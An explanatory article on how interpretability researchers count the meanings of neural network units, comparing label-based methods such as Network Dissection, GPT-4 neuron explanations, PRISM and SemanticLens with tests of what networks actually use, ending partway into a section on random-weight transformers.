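# Measuring polysemanticity: human-language labels and predictive utility

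## What it means for a unit to be polysemantic

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer by passing numbers through many small components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, want to know what each component responds to. A component is *monosemantic* if it responds to one thing and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image networks that fire on both poetry and dice. Such neurons make a network harder to explain, because researchers can't describe a neuron as simply detecting dice if it also fires on poetry.

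How many things a component responds to depends on the counter's list of concepts, so two people can get different totals for the same component. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars share nothing relevant and two unrelated features happened to end up on one neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had helped make the neuron famous in 2020, argued in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

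Someone whose list contains "cat" and "car" counts two meanings, while someone whose list contains "V shape" counts one, and both can be right about the images. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. Cat legs fit the V less obviously. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He is disputing the essay's standard for what counts as the same meaning more than its observations.

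### Units, concepts and labels

A *unit* here is any component of a network that outputs a number, called its *activation*, for each input. It may be a neuron, a channel (in an image network, a set of neurons that detect the same pattern, each at a different position in the picture) or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for describing neurons in language models, writes the activation of neuron n on input x as a_n(x). For a direction with weights φ, the activation is the projection φ·h(x), where h(x) is the list of all neuron activations in the layer.

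A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a left-facing curve. Some papers use the word for the property, and others use it for the unit that tracks the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses it for a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and also affects how the concept shows up in the network's behaviour.

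The same survey defines a *concept* as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable in different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept because it stays the same from sentence to sentence, even though a reader needs context to know which kind of "bank" is meant. Barez and colleagues add that a concept need not have a natural description in human language. A network may have a coherent, reusable category for which people have no word, here called an *unnamed concept*. This makes it harder to count a unit's meanings by looking at examples, because a unit that tracks one unnamed concept can look exactly like a unit that tracks several unrelated things.

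A *label* is the word or short description that a person or a language model assigns to a unit. A label can be wrong simply because the observer can't read some of the text that activates the unit. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Translating the Bengali also led to "pr". An observer who could not decode or translate the text would have counted three meanings.

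Polysemanticity has at least two definitions in current use. *NeuronScope* calls a neuron polysemantic when it activates on several semantically distinct patterns. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition. There must be two distinct concepts, c₁ and c₂, and inputs that contain each, such that the neuron's activation is large on both kinds of input *and* changing the activation alters the network's behaviour in ways associated with both concepts. A neuron that activates on two distinct patterns, but whose activation no later layer uses, is polysemantic only under the first definition.

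An experimenter can measure the activations, intervene, and observe the output, but neither definition includes a criterion for when two concepts are distinct. In their running text, Barez and colleagues describe the concepts as appearing unrelated from a human perspective. This works for "poetry" and "dice" but gives no guidance when one of the concepts is unnamed.

Published counts depend heavily on the definition of polysemanticity. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023 the later model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for them, and according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, working with newer AI tools, now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same network have one main meaning, according to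 Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The tools had improved by then, and the test had changed. The older project tested whether a short text predicts the activation numerically, while the newer one tests whether the neuron has a recognizable main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one side of a neuron, its positive or its negative activations, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative can count as two poles with one meaning each. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, which seems plainly correct.

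### Superposition and interference

Polysemanticity is an observed phenomenon, and *superposition* is a hypothesis about what causes it. A layer with d neurons has a d-dimensional activation space, and a network is in superposition when it represents m features as directions in that space, with m larger than d.

The smallest useful example has two neurons and five features, A to E, whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If A lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has an activation of 1 when A is present and cos 72° ≈ 0.31 when B or E is present, so it responds to three features. Rotating the five directions doesn't fix this, because a plane has only two axes and each feature would need its own. Superposition therefore implies polysemanticity.

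A later layer can check for B by projecting the activations onto B's direction. If only A is present, the check returns 0.31 even though B is absent. This false activation, or false evidence, is called *interference*. It arises because several concepts share a unit or have overlapping directions. The later layer can ignore it by setting a threshold at, say, 0.5. But if A and C are both present, one on either side of B, the check returns 0.62 and the network wrongly registers B. How much this error matters depends on how often it happens. If A and C each occur independently in one in 100 inputs, they occur together in one in 10,000, so the network can represent three extra features and rarely make this mistake. Real layers have far more room than a plane does. Only d directions can be at exact right angles to one another in d dimensions, but for any fixed small tolerance, the number of directions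 at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d.

If superposition occurs, the natural remedy is to find the overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to find them. Its encoder turns the activations h of one layer into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where a larger λ makes the SAE use fewer directions for each input. Researchers treat each learned direction as a new unit and label it by looking at the inputs that activate it. Barez and colleagues report that many of these units are far more monosemantic than neurons. They also note that SAEs and similar methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success does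 not prove the superposition hypothesis.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this could happen.

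The features may be few and at right angles to one another, but not lined up with the neurons. Training puts some pressure on features to line up, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately. This pressure is weak when features are rare, since misalignment does harm mainly when two features occur together, and noise in training can overwhelm it. In the post's experiments, small networks were trained on problems whose best solution, given the number of neurons, had one neuron per feature. With many settings, the networks settled into slightly worse solutions. Much wider networks solved the problems perfectly but were still polysemantic.

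Multiplication shows how a neuron can appear polysemantic without superposition. A layer of simple neurons can compute x·y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first, so for x = 3 and y = 1 it gets 4 − 1 = 3. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find a neuron that fires when either is large, and will report that it has two meanings. This isn't superposition, because there are only as many quantities as dimensions, two of each. One could reply that x + y is the natural feature and the neuron is monosemantic, and according to the post this is admittedly partly a matter of perspective. Rotating the axes recovers clean features in such cases, which no rotation can do in superposition.

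Features may also not be directions. Researchers have found that scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 changes how later layers interpret the image, even though scaling doesn't change the activations' direction. If the size of an activation affects its meaning as well as its strength, a unit could represent one thing at a low value and another at a high one. According to the post, this probably doesn't account for much, because methods that treat features as directions work well in practice.

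A network might also store things without features. Eight units can give each of 256 memorised items its own pattern of on and off, as an eight-digit binary number does. Each unit is then on for 128 items, which may have nothing else in common. Theorists use such constructions to prove what networks could compute in principle. These constructions often need numerical precision that no trained network has, and the post treats them as conceivable where a network must memorise a lot of patternless data.

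The post gives no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author thinks superposition causes a substantial part of what people observe. The distinction still matters for counting. Cammarata's essay offers a rival explanation, recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Whether that neuron has one meaning or three depends on whether meanings that developed from one another count as the same.

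### Black plumage and brown plumage

In a hypothetical network that classifies birds, one unit, u, has an activation of 1 on black or brown plumage and 0 on pale plumage. Someone who labels the unit "dark" counts one meaning, while someone who labels it "black" and "brown" counts two.

Suppose that the network has two more units, v for glossy feathers and w for a reddish tint, and that the next layer scores two species as follows:

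crow = max(0, u + v − 1)  
wren = max(0, u + w − 1)

| Input | u | v | w | Crow score | Wren score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black bird, u switched off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown bird, u switched off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown bird with a slight gloss | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Switching u off removes the evidence for a crow when the bird is black and the evidence for a wren when the bird is brown. The network processes the two plumages differently so, judged by that processing, u has two meanings. If the same unit were in a network that only sorts dark birds from pale ones, switching it off would have the same effect for both plumages, so it would have one meaning. The label "dark" fits u equally well in both networks, so it doesn't show whether u has one meaning or two.

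The last row shows interference. Because brown plumage has already switched u on, a slight gloss is enough to produce a crow score of 0.3. If separate units for black and brown replaced u, and the crow score read only the black one, this false evidence would drop to zero. The replacement wouldn't change the scores for a brown bird without gloss, which were already right. Someone who counts meanings by whether predictions improve would therefore split u only if the data included glossy brown birds. Even for those birds, the network's top answer is "wren" both before and after the split.

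Someone could reasonably argue that u also means "dark" in the crow-and-wren network, and that the other two units distinguish the species. Even a monosemantic unit has different effects when combined with different units. So if we count a unit's meanings by how the network processes it, we also need a rule for how different the processing must be before we count two meanings instead of one.

How many meanings a unit has depends on the standard for counting two inputs as the same. The standard can come from human language, as in methods like PRISM, which gives a unit several descriptions in words and compares them. It can also come from the network's own processing, through what later layers do with the activation. A third option is the effect on predictions, as in a newer proposal that splits a unit and checks whether the network then predicts better. For the unit u, the first standard gives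 one or two meanings, the second gives two, and the third gives a number that depends on which birds are in the test.

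## How units get labels in human language, and how labels become a score

To label a unit, you find inputs that activate it strongly and describe what they have in common. Researchers first did both by eye, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Later automated methods differ mainly in where the words come from, and most give each unit only one label. Scoring polysemanticity from labels requires several labels per unit and a way to measure how different they are.

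### Matching units to a list of concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of units in image networks. They assembled a dataset called Broden, whose annotations mark the objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours in each picture, mostly pixel by pixel. Every annotation corresponds to an English word. They then measured how well each unit picks out each of 1,197 concepts. Each unit is a channel, so it produces a coarse map of activations across the picture.

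For each unit k, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge the map to the size of the picture and keep the region where the activation passes the threshold. The score for a concept c is the overlap between that region and the annotated one, divided by the area that the two cover together (intersection over union, or IoU):

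IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the region of image x where the unit's activation exceeds its threshold, L_c(x) is the region annotated with c, and |·| is the number of pixels in a region. A unit counts as a detector for c if the score exceeds 0.04.

That is a lenient standard. In an invented example, a unit's strong regions cover 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The score is 200/3,800, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though four-fifths of its strong region lies outside lamps. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds change how many units count as detectors but leave the ranking of networks the same. That is good enough for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but it gives much less assurance about what a particular unit means.

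A unit can pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the concept with the highest score. A neuron that fires on cats and cars would be labeled as one or the other. Counting all the labels that pass wouldn't solve this, because one pixel in Broden can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. A unit that tracks the legs of black cats could then get three labels even though it has one coherent meaning.

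The list of concepts is another limit. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly even if people would recognise the concept at once. They showed paid raters 15 images per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures suit only a minority of first-layer units. These percentages cover only units that people had already managed to interpret, which were 57 of 96 in the first layer and 194 of 256 in the last.

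Bau and colleagues also tested whether any direction in activation space would match concepts as well as individual neurons do. They rotated the axes of that space by replacing the 256 units of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network can make the same predictions as the original. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which suggests that labels reflect a property of individual neurons that random mixtures mostly lack. But it also means that a score based on labels can fall sharply while every prediction stays the same, and they conclude that researchers have to measure interpretability separately from a network's ability to discriminate.

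### Predicting activations from a description

Network Dissection needs an annotated dataset and can only label units with words from that dataset. A language model can describe a unit without an annotated dataset or a fixed set of words. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) say that researchers turned to this kind of automation because there were so many neurons to interpret.

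Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern for later work with their explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons. GPT-4 first reads text excerpts together with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a short explanation. A language model acting as a simulator then reads new text and the explanation, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a_t and the simulated ones s_t:

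ρ = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that they are no help.

This rewards labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a sample of 100 tokens contains "stop" four times, twice after one of those words. A simulator using the label "the word stop" predicts four activations, two of them wrongly, and the correlation is still 0.70. If "stop" appears in the sample only after "don't" or "won't", the label scores a perfect 1.

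A low score is also hard to interpret. Bills and colleagues' method gives each neuron one explanation, so a polysemantic neuron should score badly, but so should a neuron that tracks an unnamed concept or one that GPT-4 has described poorly. As a rough estimate, if a neuron has n unrelated meanings, all equally rare and equally strong, a perfect description of one of them gives a correlation of about 1/√n. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. A score that low would require about 46 meanings per neuron if descriptions and simulation were perfect, so poor descriptions and poor simulation probably explain much of it. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did, and scores rose when it suggested possible counterexamples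 and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

One can also change the unit instead of improving its description. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in the same layer, wrote an explanation for each, and adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those simulated from the explanation. They then repeated the process. The average score rose to 0.718, which according to Bau Lab is better than roughly 98.5% of the neurons. So the layer contains directions that can be described well in words. But the procedure searches for directions that are easy to describe, so its success doesn't show whether later layers use them.

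### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, drop the assumption that one description is enough. PRISM gives every unit five descriptions and then compares them. (The paper calls the unit's activation a "feature".)

The procedure starts with a large collection of web text, cut into excerpts of 512 tokens. Kopf and colleagues record the unit's average activation on each excerpt, then take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles. Taking only the strongest excerpts could miss meanings with slightly weaker activations.

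An embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector so that similar texts get similar vectors, then converts each excerpt x into e(x). A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into k = 5 clusters by looking for five centres μ_j that keep the total squared distance small:

Σ_j Σ_{x in C_j} ‖e(x) − μ_j‖²

For each cluster C_j, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and writes a short description s_j. Square brackets in the excerpts mark the most strongly activating tokens.

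The last step turns the descriptions into a number. The same embedding model converts each description into a vector τ_j = e(s_j), and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

P = 2/(k(k − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(τ_i, τ_j), where cos(τ_i, τ_j) = τ_i·τ_j / (‖τ_i‖‖τ_j‖)

Five descriptions make ten pairs. Kopf and colleagues call P the polysemanticity score, which is confusing because a *low* P means that the descriptions differ and the unit is more polysemantic.

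An invented unit in a language model shows the arithmetic. It fires on the word "bass". Three of its clusters are about music and get the descriptions "electric guitars and amplifiers", "jazz rhythm sections" and "dance music production". The other two are about fish and get "freshwater angling" and "seafood recipes". Suppose that the three pairs within music have a cosine of 0.8, the one pair within fish has 0.7, and the six pairs that cross between the subjects have 0.3. Then

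P = (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3)/10 = 0.49

### How well PRISM's descriptions fit

Kopf and colleagues check each description by having Gemini write ten texts that contain the described concept. They compare the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The main measure, AUC, is the fraction of pairs of one Gemini text and one random text in which the Gemini text activates the unit more strongly, so a useless description should get about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

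For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions has an average AUC of 0.85. The average fell to 0.68 when Kopf and colleagues filled the clusters with unrelated sentences, and to 0.65 when they shuffled the descriptions among units. Averaged over all five descriptions, the AUC is 0.65 with the original descriptions, 0.54 with unrelated sentences and 0.52 with shuffled descriptions.

Picking the best of five descriptions raises the score even when all five are wrong, which helps explain why shuffled descriptions reach 0.65. With ten written texts and 1,000 random ones, the AUC of an irrelevant description has a standard deviation of about 0.09 if the texts are independent, so the best of five such descriptions would average about 0.61 by luck alone. The shuffled result is therefore the fair baseline for 0.85, which is still much higher.

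Comparisons with other methods need the same care, because those methods get only one attempt per unit. Kopf and colleagues include more competing methods in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. That version's AUC results are below.

| Units tested | Best rival method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
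| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE directions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE directions | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The first row compares PRISM with the explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. Those explanations score 0.64, which is almost the same as PRISM's average of 0.65 and slightly below what PRISM's best-of-five gets with shuffled descriptions. So PRISM usually produces at least one good description of a GPT-2 XL neuron, but a typical one of its five is about as good as the older single explanation.

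This matters for polysemanticity because P uses all five descriptions. If a neuron had five meanings and PRISM had described them all correctly, texts about any of them should activate the neuron. An average of 0.65 suggests that many of the descriptions don't do this, and a description that doesn't fit the unit can still lower P by being different from the others. The clearest case is the Llama neurons, whose descriptions have an average AUC of 0.52, which is hard to tell from chance, but are often nearly as dissimilar as randomly chosen ones. Kopf and colleagues take this dissimilarity as a sign of more diverse meanings, but it may come from the labelling.

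The SAE directions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, have the most similar descriptions of all, so they look the most monosemantic. But their average AUC is 0.43. Texts that Gemini wrote from the descriptions tended to activate these units less than random texts did, so five descriptions can agree with one another and all be wrong. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE directions. The cause may instead be that the procedure suits SAE directions badly, because it averages activations over whole excerpts and a direction that fires on one token in 512 would barely affect the average.

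In a small human check, seven people looked at the clusters for eight units, wrote their own labels, and rated the coherence of each set of labels from 0 to 1. Kopf and colleagues report strong agreement with PRISM overall. For one polysemantic GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. Because the participants worked from clusters that PRISM had already made, the study could test whether people describe and compare those clusters as PRISM does, but not whether five clusters were the right way to divide up the excerpts.

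### What the five clusters and the embedding build in

PRISM always returns five descriptions, however many meanings the unit has. Kopf and colleagues rely on the similarity score to tell whether those descriptions reflect one meaning or several. For example, one Gemma Scope direction got five descriptions that all concern time, in different contexts, so it scored as monosemantic. This works when the extra clusters are near-duplicates. When a unit has more than five meanings, some must share a cluster or drop out, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the descriptions cover even the most important concepts. When they varied the number of clusters, they found that using more improved the best description but made the average one worse, because coherent patterns got split up.

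The score also depends on how common each meaning is in the text. If the web corpus had less about fish, the "bass" unit might get four music clusters and one fish cluster. With the same invented cosines, six pairs at 0.8 and four at 0.3 give P = 0.60 instead of 0.49, so the unit looks less polysemantic even though it has the same two meanings. The average also can't distinguish two tight groups of descriptions from five loosely related descriptions, since ten cosines of 0.49 would give the same score of 0.49.

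The "bass" inputs share only their spelling, but Kopf and colleagues prompt Gemini to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the excerpts, so the descriptions may never mention it. The same problem would arise for the "pr" neuron that Cammarata described. PRISM's showcase example is a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM gives it five descriptions, including quantities, time periods and indefinite articles. These could be several meanings, or one meaning split across five descriptions, since an indefinite article often introduces a quantity ("a dozen", "an hour").

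The embedding model calculates the distance between two descriptions from their wording alone. "Black plumage" and "brown plumage" are similar phrases, so a unit with those two labels would probably look monosemantic even in a network that processes black birds and brown birds quite differently. A unit can also look polysemantic when the network has a single use for two things that people rarely mention together.

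The most fundamental limitation, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge, is that their descriptions cover only concepts that natural language can express. They may miss complicated syntactic structures or algorithmic concepts that are hard to put into words. For a unit that represents one of these, Gemini would still write five descriptions, each probably about the surface topic of its cluster, and P would then mostly measure how varied those topics were.

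### SemanticLens: similarity without descriptions

One way around this is to compare the examples directly. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) do this for image networks in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most (30 were enough in their main experiments) and crop each one to the part that matters for the neuron. A second, larger network, mostly a version of CLIP, then turns each crop into a vector. CLIP represents images and text in one shared space.

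A clustering algorithm then divides the neuron's vectors into two groups, V₁ and V₂. Dreyer and colleagues add up the vectors in each group and compare the two sums. Their general formula subtracts the average pairwise similarity from 1, and with two groups this reduces to

I_poly = 1 − cos(Σ_{v in V₁} v, Σ_{v in V₂} v)

Here a *higher* score means more polysemantic. If a neuron's groups were cats and cars, and the cosine between their sums were 0.3 (again invented), the score would be 0.7. The groups don't need names, so a pattern without a name can still count as one thing if the second network places its examples close together.

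SemanticLens replaces the words with a second network's measure of similarity, which human judgement helped to select. Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people online and found correlations above 0.74 between their interpretability measures and human ratings. They tried another formula for polysemanticity, based on how much clearer the examples become after splitting, but it matched people's answers less well. They also report that similarity scores from newer versions of CLIP match people's judgements better than those from older versions. SemanticLens therefore gives a good estimate of how mixed a neuron's examples look to a person, but weaker evidence of how mixed they are for the network under study.

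Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they discuss whether two neurons duplicate each other. They note that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are semantically similar but may work very differently in a model that has to tell the two animals apart. The same applies to a single neuron that fires on both. Fixing the number of groups at two is another limitation, because if a neuron has four meanings, they have to be combined into two sums.

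### The case for human labels

People want interpretability so that they can understand a model, check whether its decisions have an acceptable basis, and correct it if they don't. All of this requires a description in human language that a person can compare with what they already know. Suppose that a unit in a medical model tracks one coherent pattern that nobody can describe. An auditor can't tell whether the pattern is a sign of disease or a quirk of the camera, so the unit is as opaque to her as one that mixes two patterns. On this view, a unit that nobody can describe has not been interpreted, even if it tracks a single pattern. Bau and colleagues similarly define interpretability as alignment with human concepts, because what counts as disentangled depends on what people perceive as mixed up.

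I think this is right about interpretation, and it's a good reason to measure how well people can describe units. But a unit that no one has described may still have only one meaning, just as an untranslated sentence may.

When a unit matches no label, the list of labels is often just incomplete. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons that mattered for an image classifier's "ox" class but matched none of their prepared labels. When they inspected the examples by hand, they easily identified Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three happened to occur alongside oxen in the dataset, but none is a good reason to classify something as an ox, so the labels exposed a fault that anyone can recognise.

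Dreyer and colleagues also labelled the neurons of a model that classifies skin images. They compared the labels with the checklist dermatologists use to look for melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Some neurons matched legitimate signs, such as an irregular streak or a blue-white veil. Others matched rulers, plasters and reddened skin. The model relied heavily on these, and used plasters and red skin as evidence against melanoma.

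Knowing the names, the researchers could remove training images that contained the artefacts and paste artificial ones onto others at random, so that a retrained model would learn to ignore them. This greatly reduced the model's sensitivity to the artefacts. They also tried a simpler correction, deleting the 40 of 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer that they had labelled as spurious. Accuracy on clean melanoma images rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with these corrections, but the model without the 40 neurons was still highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered its accuracy by more than 20%.

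## Whether a label says what the network uses a unit for

Dreyer and colleagues' labels described what the 40 spurious neurons responded to, but didn't cover all the evidence the skin-image model used. Someone who labels a unit "black plumage" could be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different test: that the unit fires on black plumage, that it fires on nothing else, or that the network uses it to process black plumage.

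*Sensitivity* is the share of concept-containing inputs that activate the unit. *Precision* is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. The *causal effect* is the change in a chosen output when an experimenter alters the unit's activation but not the input. Measuring sensitivity or precision requires choosing a cutoff for what counts as activating the unit, while measuring a causal effect requires choosing an output and a replacement value for the activation.

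In a hypothetical example, three units in a bird classifier all get the label "black plumage", and a researcher tests them on 100 photos of black birds and 900 photos of other birds.

| Unit | Black birds that activate it | Other birds that activate it | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy lost on black birds without it | Accuracy lost on other birds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |
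| Q | 30 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 20 points | 0 points |
| R | 90 | 270 | 90% | 25% | 20 points | 20 points |

P fits the label "black plumage" best if we judge only by when the units fire. A researcher can read black plumage from P's activation, so P *encodes* it, but switching P off does not hurt the classifier's performance. The network *uses* Q for black plumage, although someone who relied on Q to find black birds would miss 70 of them. The network also uses R for black plumage, but it uses R just as much for other birds, so the label describes only part of what R does.

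A researcher who reads only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can't find inputs that should activate it, according to its label, but don't. The researcher also learns little about weaker activations, and nothing about how the unit affects the network's output, because nobody has altered the unit.

### The same neuron in different datasets

A label based on the inputs that most strongly activate a unit depends on which inputs the researcher had. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, any one of which would have supported a confident label. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia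 began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and represented each sentence by one vector from the last layer. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that most activated a neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction, and some held random sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

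Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's axes and found that random mixtures of units did much worse than the original units. But their test was more demanding than looking for a pattern in ten sentences, which only requires those ten to have something in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction often share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences come from a different part of the space in each one. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

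A BERT neuron can still encode something consistent across datasets even when its top ten sentences suggest a different label in each one. The same researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, while a random order would produce it 1.7% of the time. It happened in all four datasets at once for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce.

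The 2.5 patterns are a poor estimate of how many meanings a neuron has, because a neuron with one meaning could produce all of them. PRISM partly avoids this problem by drawing on a wider range of activations. But it uses a single web corpus and groups the excerpts by similarity, and excerpts selected for almost any direction would probably form clusters with recognisable topics. Several coherent descriptions are therefore weak evidence of several meanings, unless random directions get fewer such descriptions.

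### Similar texts that fail to activate a unit

The BERT result dates from 2021 and concerns one vector per sentence. Researchers now label SAE directions by their activations on individual tokens, and some have tested whether those directions respond to new text of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 snippets that activated each direction and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more like them. If the snippets all mention watermelons, the new texts should too. A direction's sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate it.

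Tian and colleagues deliberately gave the language model no description of the unit, because if a text written from a description fails to activate a unit, either the description or the unit may be at fault. In preliminary tests, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to activate the unit. They think some descriptions were too general.

One sensitivity test used one of the largest Gemma Scope SAEs, which has about a million directions. Most of the units tested scored well for sensitivity. Of 1,347 units whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer. So units with good label scores usually have good sensitivity, but not always.

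GPT-4.1-mini might have written poor imitations, so people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a unit with the unit's real examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of texts that did activate the unit. Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

The 6% is probably too low for the SAE as a whole. The researchers kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 units, excluding those that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text around the activating token was cut short. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler units. They also report that, across seven variants, average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

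These results help explain PRISM's poor score on Gemma Scope directions. When Tian and colleagues worked from examples and used short texts, most units responded. The two studies didn't test the same units, but the contrast suggests that much of the problem came from PRISM's descriptions, or from averaging activations over 512 tokens.

Low sensitivity can have more than one cause. Training an SAE to use few directions can keep a general "math" unit from firing whenever a more specific "algebra" unit fires. The label "math" is then misleading, because people would expect it to cover algebra. The unit may instead follow a distinction that people don't notice. The test counts two texts as similar if they look similar to a person, so a unit that reliably tracks an unnamed concept could fail it.

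### Accurate labels for untrained networks

Labels can also score well in networks with randomised weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on randomised copies of them. One kind of copy had the model's weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a third kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) but randomised everything else.

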